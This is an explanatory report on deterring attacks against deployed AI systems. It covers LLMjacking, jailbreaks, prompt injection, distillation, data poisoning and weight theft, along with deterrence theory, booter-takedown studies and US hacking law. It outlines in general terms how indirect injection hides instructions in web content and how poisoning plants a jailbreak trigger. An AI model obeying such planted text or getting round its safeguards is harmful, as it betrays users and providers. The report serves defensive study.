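# Deterring Attackers of Deployed AI Systems

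## What it means to deter attacks on AI systems

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use by customers or the public, together with the accounts, interfaces and tools they use to reach it. Most of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text. Many also work as agents that browse the web, send email or run code for a user. Attackers want computing that someone else pays for, answers that the developer forbids, other people's data, or a shortcut to building a competing product. Deterring such an attack means stopping it by getting the attacker to decide against it.

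### The attacks and who gains from them

LLMjacking is the use or resale of access to a language model through stolen keys or accounts. A key is a string that a program sends to show that it may use a paid service. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reported an early case for the security company Sysdig, in which intruders took cloud credentials from a vulnerable machine and used them to target ten hosted LLM services. The thief uses the model for free or sells the access, and the account's owner gets the bill. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), the buyers include people banned by LLM providers and entities in sanctioned countries. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, relays figures Google published in November 2026, which show that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day and some reached $1 million before the access ended. One reseller,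 which Google believes runs on stolen keys, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. The attacker is the user, who gains that output.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is again the user, who types commands meant to override those of the company running the application, perhaps to extract private data or use the model's tools against the company's systems. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces both forms to the same weakness: an LLM receives data and instructions through one channel. Indirect injection benefits a third party and often harms the user.

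Research has partly documented who these third parties are. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems. Of these, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 demanded a positive review and 48 promoted a job candidate. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. More than 4,000 told AI systems to leave personal or copyrighted material alone, and about 3,000 were meant to expose bots. The people behind those last two groups are mostly defending their own pages, so punishing every hidden instruction would punish many people who aren't attackers.

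In a distillation campaign, a rival developer queries a model in bulk, often through false accounts, to train its own model on the answers. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival who does it covertly gets abilities for a fraction of the time and money that developing them would take. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

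Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data. An attacker might buy web domains that a training dataset points to and replace their content. The attack benefits whoever knows what the model learned from it, such as a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak or a habit of suggesting insecure code.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they amount to the model itself. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying or risking the loss of an account. NIST notes that someone who controls a model's parameters can also remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Rival developers and foreign states have the most obvious use for a stolen copy.

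### Punishment, denial and disruption

Suppose someone resells stolen keys for a living. If they quit because a prosecutor has led them to expect a fine or prison term, and they decide the business isn't worth the risk, they have been deterred by punishment. If they quit because the keys' owners set low spending limits and replace keys often, so that each theft takes more work and earns less, they have been deterred by denial. Police may instead disrupt the business by seizing the reseller's servers. Disruption stops an attacker by removing their tools, accounts, servers or liberty, whether or not it changes anyone's choices.

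Disruption lasts only until the attacker regains the means to resume, and new accounts are easy to get. Anthropic describes resale networks that replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The bans removed accounts but evidently did not persuade the operators to stop.

A single measure can act in several of these ways at once, which makes it hard to measure each effect separately. A ban removes an account and also makes further attacks harder, since replacing the account takes money or effort. An arrest takes one person out of action and may frighten others. If attacks fall after an arrest, the fall alone isn't enough to tell which effect caused it. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin finds a similar problem in many studies of imprisonment and crime rates, which mix the deterrent effect of prison with incapacitation,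 the crimes that prison prevents simply by holding people inside it.

Criminologists also separate specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the person who suffers it, from general deterrence, its effect on others who hear of it. Nagin and two co-authors reviewed the research on reoffending and found that prison, compared with penalties such as probation, either has no effect on it or slightly increases it. A prison sentence could still deter people who have never served one.

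Deterrence can also be partial. In restrictive deterrence, the attacker continues but attacks less often, more briefly or more cautiously to avoid capture. Greater caution has a drawback for the victim, because it makes the attacker harder to find. In displacement, the attack moves to another target, method or country. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham considered both outcomes in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He argued that a legislator who cannot prevent every offence should at least steer offenders towards the less harmful of two offences, and then give them a reason to do no more harm than their purpose requires. On this view, displacement is a success if the new offence does less harm than the old one.

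How much displacement to expect is uncertain. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers on the few addresses where most crime occurs. The evaluations found no material shift of crime to neighbouring streets, and some found that crime fell there too. Attacks on AI systems may move more easily, because a burglar who changes neighbourhood has to learn the new one, while an attacker with a working script may only need to point it at another provider.

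### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Three properties of a penalty recur in all of this work: how likely, how severe and how prompt it is. They go back to the eighteenth century, when the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that the offender hopes to escape. He held that the penalty, allowing for how certain it was, had to exceed the expected benefit of the crime, and he called any severity beyond that tyrannical. He also wanted punishment to come quickly, because a short interval links it to the crime in people's minds.

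Bentham turned the same ideas into rough rules for calculating penalties. The penalty must outweigh the profit of the offence, and it must be heavier the less certain it is or the later it comes. For habitual, profitable offences that the authorities rarely detect (his example was counterfeiting), it should also cover the profit of earlier offences that went unpunished. Resale of stolen AI access fits that description fairly well. Bentham thus lets severity make up for a lack of certainty, which Beccaria doubted it could do.

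Modern evidence mostly favours Beccaria. Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and they show how little an increase in an already heavy penalty tends to buy:

- In California, a third conviction for certain serious felonies could bring 25 years or more. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit.
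- In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offending barely changed at age 18, when the adult courts and their harsher penalties take over.
- A national survey found that young men who reached the age of majority put their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher than before. There was no convincing sign that they committed less crime.
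- In a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Unlike the other four trials, the fine-payment trial involved a jail term that was short but nearly certain. Studies of policing support the same conclusion. In one randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at crime hot spots cut total crime calls by 6% to 13%.

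Nagin concludes from this that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, which is a narrower claim than the usual slogan about the certainty of punishment. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances that the authorities catch the offender, that they then prosecute, that a court convicts and that it imposes a penalty. Nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and there is little on whether making prison more certain after an arrest deters anyone. One possible reason that apprehension deters is that an arrest can bring disgrace and the loss of a job before any court has ruled.

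The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) gives the same ranking, but it is based on an earlier essay by Nagin, so it adds no independent support. There is less evidence on swiftness. A review from the research firm NSI (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, since researchers have seldom measured swiftness and its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later but some people would rather get a prison term over with.

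Most of this research concerns street crime, and one of Nagin's historical cases suggests caution in applying it to attacks on AI systems. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the whole Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose less, presumably because visible police had done little to prevent it. Attacks on AI systems are closer to fraud. The certainty of punishment may well still matter more than its severity in deterring them, but the size of the effects is unknown.

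### When an attack pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the reasoning its modern form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Put in money, and for an attacker who neither likes nor dislikes risk, an attack pays when

G > C + p × F

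G is the gain from the attack, and C is its cost, including whatever the attacker could have earned by doing something else. The chance of punishment is p, and F is the punishment's equivalent in money. Becker converts a prison term into money by summing the prisoner's lost earnings and the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker spends $5,000 to steal access and expects to make $50,000 from it. Being punished would be as bad for the attacker as losing $500,000, but the chance of punishment is only 0.75%, so the expected penalty is $3,750. Including that penalty, the attack costs $8,750 and leaves an expected profit of $41,250.

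| Change | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,750 | $41,250 |
| F doubles to $1,000,000 | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| p rises to 10% | $50,000 | −$5,000 |
| G falls by 95%, to $2,500 | $3,750 | −$6,250 |

Doubling the punishment hardly matters. At these odds, F would have to reach $6 million for the attacker to break even, and few attackers have that much to lose. Beccaria had noticed the underlying problem, which is that a person can suffer only so much. Raising p to 10%, just above the break-even point of 9%, makes the attack unprofitable on average. Deterrence by denial works without punishment. Cutting the gain by 95% leaves $2,500, which is less than the $5,000 the attack costs, so the attacker loses money even if nobody punishes them.

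The table is a little unfair to severity, because F only doubles while p rises more than thirteenfold. In the formula the two simply multiply, and doubling p to 1.5% would achieve exactly what doubling F does. Becker in fact showed that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously, since catching people costs money. The case for certainty therefore has to come from how people behave. Becker's fuller version replaces money with utility, the value a person puts on an outcome:

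expected utility = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence. For someone who enjoys risk, a given percentage rise in p deters more than the same percentage rise in F. For someone who dislikes risk, the reverse is true. Becker inferred from the common experience of judges, who thought certainty mattered more, that offenders on balance like risk. Nagin's point about the cost of arrest offers another explanation, and it doesn't require criminals to be gamblers.

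The rule assumes that the attacker knows the odds, weighs them and is within reach of whoever does the punishing. As Becker pointed out, the approach doesn't need perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. But attackers respond to the chance of punishment they believe they face, so a rise in p won't deter them if they don't hear about it. Bentham insisted that "all men calculate", and thought the desire for money was the most calculating passion. The rule therefore fits a key reseller or a company running a distillation campaign better than a teenager who jailbreaks a chatbot to impress friends.

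Reach is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. The value of p depends on whether anyone can link the attack to a person or company, and then on whether a court or government can act against them. For an attacker beyond reach, p is zero, so F does not matter and the rule reduces to comparing G with C.

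## What past enforcement did to repeat hacking

Becker's rule predicts fewer attacks when attackers expect to be caught. The best tests of this come from ordinary computer crime, such as break-ins to servers and attacks that knock websites offline. Few of these studies have an ideal comparison, but they count offences more directly than most burglary research can, because computers can log attacks that victims never report.

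### Counting attacks

Suppose attackers hit a company's systems 1,000 times a month and the company notices 40% of the attacks, so it records 400. Prosecutors then charge several of the attackers, and in the same month the company buys better monitoring. Attacks fall to 700, but the company now notices 60% of them and records 420. Recorded attacks have risen by 5% even though actual attacks have fallen by 30%.

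The count can also overstate the effect of enforcement. If the arrests only make attackers more careful, the share of attacks the company notices might drop from 40% to 30%. The same 1,000 attacks then produce 300 records instead of 400, and enforcement seems to have prevented a quarter of the attacks when it prevented none. A count is therefore useful only if the detection rate stays the same before and after the enforcement. Researchers often use honeypots for this, which are decoy computers set up only to attract and record attacks.

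Even a perfect count needs a baseline, an estimate of how many attacks would have happened anyway. Last month's total is a poor one if attacks were already growing, or if they always rise in the school holidays. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a model to a long run of past counts and check whether attacks after an intervention fall below the level that the trend and the season predict. The main studies of website attacks use a version of this equation:

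log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + s(month) + c × D(t)

Here a is the starting level, b is the growth trend and s is the seasonal pattern. D(t) equals 1 in the weeks when the intervention might be having an effect and 0 in all others. The effect is c, and since the model uses logarithms, the percentage change is e^c − 1. A value of −0.393 for c means attacks were about 32% below the expected level.

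c also includes the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks. A comparison group reduces this problem. If attacks fall in a country that ran a police campaign and keep rising in a similar country that didn't, a worldwide change is a poor explanation for the difference. Random assignment is better still, because chance alone decides who faces the threat of punishment.

Separating deterrence from disruption requires other evidence. If police seize a service and attacks recover as soon as it reopens, disruption alone can explain the drop. If attacks stay low after it reopens, or also fall at services that the police left alone, some customers were probably deterred. A rise at those other services suggests displacement. The clearest tests use measures that take nothing away from the attacker, because disruption can't explain their effects.

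### Warning banners on hacked computers

The criminologist David Maimon and several co-authors tested on-screen warnings on honeypots at a large American university. Each honeypot rejected a set number of login attempts, between 150 and 200 in one trial, before letting the intruder in, so that the break-in looked genuine. Some computers, chosen at random, then displayed a warning banner. Intruders could use the computer for 30 days.

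*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reported two trials of a warning banner, one with 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins and the other with 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins. Intruders who saw the banner were no more likely to leave at once and came back just as often, but their visits were shorter. The banner shortened repeat visits less on high-bandwidth computers, which are presumably worth more to an intruder.

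According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register that rates crime-prevention programmes, the banner was a long legal notice that threatened criminal and civil penalties and stated that evidence might go to the police. For the smaller trial, the register lists 520 break-ins on the 42 computers with a banner and 451 on the 44 without. The computers with a banner therefore had slightly more break-ins each, but the difference was not statistically significant. The register describes the effect on the length of break-ins as small.

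*The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial, run from April to November 2013, of a shorter banner with only a notice that the system was recording intruders. Intruders broke into 660 computers, which the researchers had split into four groups with the banner, monitoring software, both or neither. Intruders broke in 2,942 times and typed at least one command in 1,318 of those break-ins.

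Two summaries of this trial report that the banner did not stop people returning, but they differ on whether it changed what intruders did. According to START, a terrorism research consortium that publicised the work, the banner affected whether intruders typed commands on their first and second visits. CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference in commands on the first visit. Given this conflict, any effect on first-visit commands is unlikely to be large.

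*Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) examined 502 computers that intruders entered between October 2011 and April 2012. The number matches the larger of the two 2014 trials, so this is probably a new analysis of the same intruders, not an independent confirmation. Overall, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders browsed the computer's folders or changed permissions on its files.

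Testa and colleagues found that intruders with ordinary accounts were less likely to type commands when they saw the banner, while those with administrator accounts ignored it. Researchers who test enough subgroups can find an effect in one of them by chance, so this result needs repeating. Even if the effect is real, it is not very reassuring, because intruders with administrator accounts can do the most damage and accounted for 415 of the 553 incidents in the analysis.

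CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective". That is fair if the aim is to keep intruders from returning, but a little harsh if shorter visits count as a benefit. However, the trials tested only a written threat. Nobody arrested the intruders afterward, so anyone who came back several times had reason to think the threat was empty. Some of the visitors may also have been automated scripts, which don't read banners. Intruders who left early could have moved on to computers that the researchers weren't monitoring.

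### Sentences, seizures and adverts

Studies of real punishment are mostly about distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. The buyers are often young, and many want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booter operators interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police.

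Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers, using the victim's address as a forged sender address. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. A honeypot can imitate one of these servers and record whom the booter is attacking, so the count of attacks doesn't depend on victims or police noticing them.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. It found five periods when attacks were significantly below the expected level and matched each to an event in the news.

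| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter market (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a teenager over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
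| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

Attacks fell most after the Mirai sentence, but other events may have disrupted the market in the same weeks. Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. Harsher sentences don't seem to have reduced attacks more, either. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the operator of the Titaniumstresser booter to 24 months, and attacks showed no detectable drop. The vDOS teenager received a suspended sentence of 16 months, and attacks fell by a quarter. These cases are too few to be conclusive, but they fit Nagin's finding that heavier penalties add little deterrence.

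The measures with the longest effects hit many booters at once. HackForums closed its market after its owner had a phone call with an FBI agent. The closure involved no arrest but made booters harder to find, which is closer to denial than to punishment. The Webstresser operation removed only one service, and the booter market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

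Collier and colleagues located the dips first and then looked for events to explain them. Their timeline has more than a dozen events, so some matches could be coincidences. Events also overlap. In December 2016, police in 13 countries moved against booter customers and made 34 arrests, in the middle of the 13-week dip that the table attributes to HackForums. The arrests may have caused part of that dip.

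Differences between countries give some evidence that the Webstresser takedown itself reduced attacks. After it, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, where booter customers have less reason to fear extradition. Britain doesn't fit this pattern, since attacks didn't fall significantly there either.

The December 2018 seizures show how displacement can be mistaken for deterrence. They closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. One of the closed booters returned in March 2019 under a similar name. From then on, the attack totals booters publish on their own websites grew again, while the honeypot counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues believe booters were switching to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic straight to the victim. Honeypots that pose as badly configured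 servers can't detect those attacks.

The most encouraging result came from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States, with slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 on a common scale. During the campaign, growth sped up in the United States, to a slope of 6.8, but stopped in Britain, where the slope was −0.1. Attacks in Britain began growing again in August.

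The adverts didn't shut down booters or block their customers, so disruption can't explain the change. Collier and colleagues hesitate to call the effect classical deterrence. They argue that the adverts undermined a common belief among booter users that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. But this seems little different from deterrence, since someone who learns that an act is a crime also learns that it can be punished.

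One campaign in one country is weak evidence, especially when it began within days of the vDOS sentence in a British court. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven later European campaigns with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in attacks where the adverts ran with the change where they didn't. A later review describes the results as mixed and short-term, so the British campaign may have been unusually effective.

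Payment companies have also hurt booters. Collier and colleagues cite research finding that after PayPal closed accounts linked to the trade, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. They think vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Police then tried the same approach on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those in operation, and police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

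*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks what followed. The researchers hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, and they followed the booters' channels on the messaging app Telegram. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the May seizures, all 11 came back, taking a median of 42 hours.

The December seizures drove away most of the booters' customers, at least for a while. The replacement domains drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though many had nearly the same name. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. New booters may have picked up the business, or customers may have found other ways to attack. The two biggest services, which together claimed more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

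Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures. They used four data sources, two of them honeypot networks. The table converts their regression coefficients into percentages and includes their estimate for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Source of the counts | December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021 | May 2023 seizures |
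|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% | +27% (n.s.) |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24% (n.s.) | −33% (n.s.) |
| Alerts from the network company Netscout (attack types typical of booters) | −16% | −18% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (n.s.) | 0% (n.s.) |

The Christmas column makes it hard to credit the police with the whole fall, because attacks in the Hopscotch and Netscout data had dropped about as much a year earlier. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound on the takedown's effect. They also chose the period of each effect partly by testing which start and end dates fitted best, which makes a significant result easier to get. Even so, all four sources show a significant fall after the December seizures and no significant fall after the May seizures.

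There are some signs that operators were deterred. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned. Two operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work, and in some Telegram messages people called the business too risky now that the police were acting. In a few HackForums posts, users said they feared arrest, whereas five years earlier users had mostly mocked the skills of the British police.

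The NCA tried to add to this unease by running fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. The sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but most of the interest faded within about a week.

Vu and colleagues suggest that the May seizures achieved so little because takedowns mainly drive out people with a weak commitment to the business. Anyone who had rebuilt a booter in December had already shown that losing a domain would not make them quit, and had some practice at rebuilding. In May, the nine booters that had lost domains before typically had a new one working an hour after registering it. This result is discouraging for deterring repeat attackers, because each round of enforcement leaves a more determined group for the next one.

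The customers were easier for police to pursue. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy, a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor, so police could have traced many of the customers. Police have generally warned customers instead of prosecuting them, because they believe most are minors.

The trade outlived all of this. In December 2024 police seized another 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action.

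Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, can recover quickly too. In 2024, an international police coalition disrupted LockBit, one of the most notorious gangs, in Operation Cronos. Vu and colleagues point out that it resurfaced a week later. This quick return doesn't prove that the operation failed, because the gang could have come back with fewer partners and fewer paying victims, as the booters came back with fewer visitors. Police use such operations partly because they often can't arrest the people responsible, who live in countries that won't hand them over.

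### When countries cooperate

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the first international treaty on cybercrime, commits its members to outlawing offences such as hacking and helping one another investigate them. If attackers care about being caught, attacks should fall where the treaty is in force. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) tested this with records of DDoS attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

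According to a 2017 summary from HKUST, Hui's university in Hong Kong, enforcing the convention was associated with an average fall of 11.8% in attacks. In countries that enforced it without reservations (formal statements that a country won't apply some part of a treaty), the fall was as large as 68.7%, or about 96 fewer victims per country per day. Countries that enforced it with reservations saw no decline. One reservation, about preserving stored computer data for foreign investigators, was associated with more attacks.

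Attacks rose in countries that did not enforce the convention, which the researchers attribute to displacement. This complicates the comparison between enforcing countries and the rest, which otherwise looks like good evidence that attackers respond to the chance of being caught. If two countries have 1,000 attacks each, and 100 attacks move from one to the other when the first begins to enforce the convention, the totals become 900 and 1,100. A study comparing the two would find a gap of 200 attacks, even though criminals had only changed targets and the overall number was the same. The researchers call the deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement "ambiguous at best".

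An earlier working paper, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), covered 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention cut the attacks originating in a country by about 16% to 25%. This drop is harder to explain by attackers changing targets. But attackers can route their traffic through other countries, so an attack may seem to come from a country where the attacker doesn't live.

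Neither study could assign the treaty at random. Governments that joined early and enforced it fully may have been improving their police and network security anyway, which could explain some of the fall.

Hacker forum posts that Hui and colleagues reproduce in an appendix suggest that at least some attackers think about jurisdiction. One user recommended using a proxy in another country, because the company running it wouldn't have to hand over the user's address. Another, from Eastern Europe, asked whether anyone had made money by threatening businesses with DDoS attacks, since the local laws were lax. Users' estimates of the risk varied widely, which shows that an attacker's perception of the risk can be far from the real one. One user put the chance of a police visit at 10–20% in the United States and 40–50% in Europe, while another wrote that nobody ever gets caught. The researchers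 picked these posts as illustrations, so the posts can't show how common such thinking is.

By December 2025, 134 of 193 states had largely written cybercrime offences into their laws, up from 106 in February 2020, according to the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention. In Asia, only half had done so. Having these laws also falls well short of promptly helping foreign investigators, which is what seemed to matter in the study of DDoS attacks.

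### How far the findings apply to AI systems

Resellers of stolen AI access are the closest match to booters. Both sell cheap monthly subscriptions to people who need little technical skill. Small booters depend on a few large ones for the attacks they sell. Ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues observed at seized domains. If the trade in AI access is similarly concentrated, police would do better to seize the main suppliers together than to seize small shops one at a time. They should still expect many sellers to return within days.

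Resellers of AI access may be easier to disrupt than booters, because they need working keys, which the AI provider can cancel. Booters can use badly configured servers all over the internet, which nobody can switch off at once. Seizing a reseller's shop and cancelling its keys on the same day might therefore have an effect that lasts longer than six weeks, though the booter studies can't confirm that.

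The banner experiments are less encouraging. An AI provider could easily show a warning to users whose prompts look like an attack. The warning might make some of them stop sooner, but there is little reason to think it would keep them from coming back. In a distillation campaign, a program sends the queries and collects the answers, so a person may never see the warning.

The pattern of returning booters probably carries over to AI systems. A provider's first large round of bans will tend to remove casual offenders and leave those with spare accounts and a routine for replacing them, like the resale networks Anthropic describes. A strong result from the first round is therefore a poor predictor of how well the second will work.

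These studies are much less informative about companies and governments. Many of the booter operators who appeared in court were in their teens or early twenties. A company that copies a rival's model has staff, revenue and perhaps foreign customers, so it has more to lose from a penalty, but it may also have a government that protects it. The treaty research is the most relevant here because it suggests that attackers exploit gaps in cooperation between countries, though its data are about 20 years old and concern a different crime.

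Measurement will also be harder. DDoS researchers could compare several independent counts, while an AI provider mostly sees attacks on its own systems. If it bans a group of attackers who then move to a competitor, its figures improve even though the total number of attacks stays the same. Better detection would also distort the figures, as the invented company's monitoring did. Researchers could partly address these problems by planting decoy keys where thieves will find them and counting attempts to use them before and after an arrest.

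The British adverts are cheap enough to be worth copying, but they relied on the fact that buying a DDoS attack is a crime. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot or trains a model on its answers may believe that this is legal, and in some cases may be right, so a warning about punishment may not deter them.

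## Which attacks on AI systems break the law

Whether an attack on an AI system is illegal in the United States depends mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1984, decades before anyone could attack a computer with instructions written in ordinary English. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue.

### What the CFAA forbids

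Four of its offences could apply to attacks on AI systems:

- Obtaining information by deliberately getting into a computer "without authorization", or by a use of it that "exceeds authorized access".
- Accessing a computer in either of those ways with intent to defraud, and obtaining something of value. The text on WIPO Lex, a database of national laws, makes an exception if the offender gets only the use of the computer, worth no more than $5,000 in a year.
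- Knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command", and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorization.
- Trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud.

The Act applies to "protected" computers, but courts include practically anything with an internet connection, so every hosted AI service qualifies.

Access without authorization means getting into a system one has no right to use, perhaps with another person's password. Exceeding authorized access concerns people who may use part of a system, and judges disagreed for years about what it meant. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) found four federal appeals courts that applied it to breaches of a policy or terms of service, and three that required the user to get past a technical barrier.

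*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) adopted a narrow reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a police database for information he meant to sell. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Because Van Buren had access to the database, his motive did not matter, and the Court overturned his conviction.

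A password is clearly a gate, but the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether a contract or policy could also be one. A commentary for Lawfare, a legal affairs website, still read the decision as meaning that breaking terms of service is not a crime. EFF, a digital rights group, thought most of the opinion suggested that a gate has to be a technical barrier. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* treats it as unsettled whether a letter ordering someone to stay away can close a gate.

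The damage offence requires some impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, but it doesn't depend on gates. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 analysis of prompt injection, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar found that courts read "damage" broadly enough to include a flood of emails that slowed a company's network. But courts generally don't treat a leak of confidential information as damage, because the data and the system still work.

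Victims who sue under the CFAA usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating an attack and repairing the system, as well as revenue lost while the service was down. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reads Van Buren as limiting these suits to technological harms. On that reading, if a rival illegally extracts answers that would have cost $200,000 and the provider spends $3,000 investigating, only the $3,000 counts and the provider can't sue.

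### Stolen keys

Someone who uses a stolen API key has no authorization from the customer or the provider, and the model's answers are information obtained from a protected computer. Albert and colleagues think liability is almost certain when an attacker has no right to use the model at all. If the stolen use is worth more than $5,000 in a year, the fraud offence also applies, and some victims in Google's figures lost twenty times that in a day.

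Anyone who sells the keys also risks a trafficking charge. A reseller may instead keep the keys and sell access through a relay, a server that forwards customers' prompts to the AI provider. The ordinary access offence then fits, because the reseller's own server accesses the provider's system.

It is less clear whether the customers break the law, because the CFAA punishes intentional access without authorization, and someone who pays $60 a month for unlimited use may not know that the keys are stolen. A warning advert like the British ones would make it harder for customers to claim ignorance.

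### Jailbreaks by paying users

The debate over whether fooling a model counts as hacking predates popular chatbots. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues asked how the CFAA would apply to attacks such as altering a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. Such an attacker manipulates what the machine perceives without breaking into it. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty, since the user is allowed to type into the chat box.

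Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that using prompts to defeat an AI system's safeguards is hacking, because the user bypasses code that separates permitted content from forbidden content. The forbidden text counts as information, whether the computer had stored it or generated it on request. The wording of a prompt can also prove intent, for instance when a user adds a string of symbols designed to defeat refusals.

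Kilovaty's best argument is an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and gets records they have no right to see. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, even though the form is open to everyone.

Kerr also holds that code must be a real barrier, not a speed bump. Kilovaty admits this test is hard to apply to AI, where many safeguards look more like speed bumps. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes them as extremely brittle and cites research in which customisation costing less than a dollar removed the guardrails from a version of ChatGPT.

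Albert and colleagues find Van Buren ambiguous about whether jailbreakers are liable. Some passages suggest that the offender must enter a forbidden part of the computer. A jailbreaker doesn't do this, and is more like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages require only that the offender obtain information from an off-limits area, however they do it. On that reading, even getting past a simple safety filter might be enough. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

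The case that a prompt breaks the law seems strongest when it retrieves existing information that the provider meant to hide, such as another customer's records. The case is weaker when a jailbreak makes a model write malware or bomb instructions. The model composes that text with the same weights it uses for every other answer, and text that didn't exist before the prompt was hardly "located" in a forbidden area. Courts also resolve remaining doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, under a rule called lenity.

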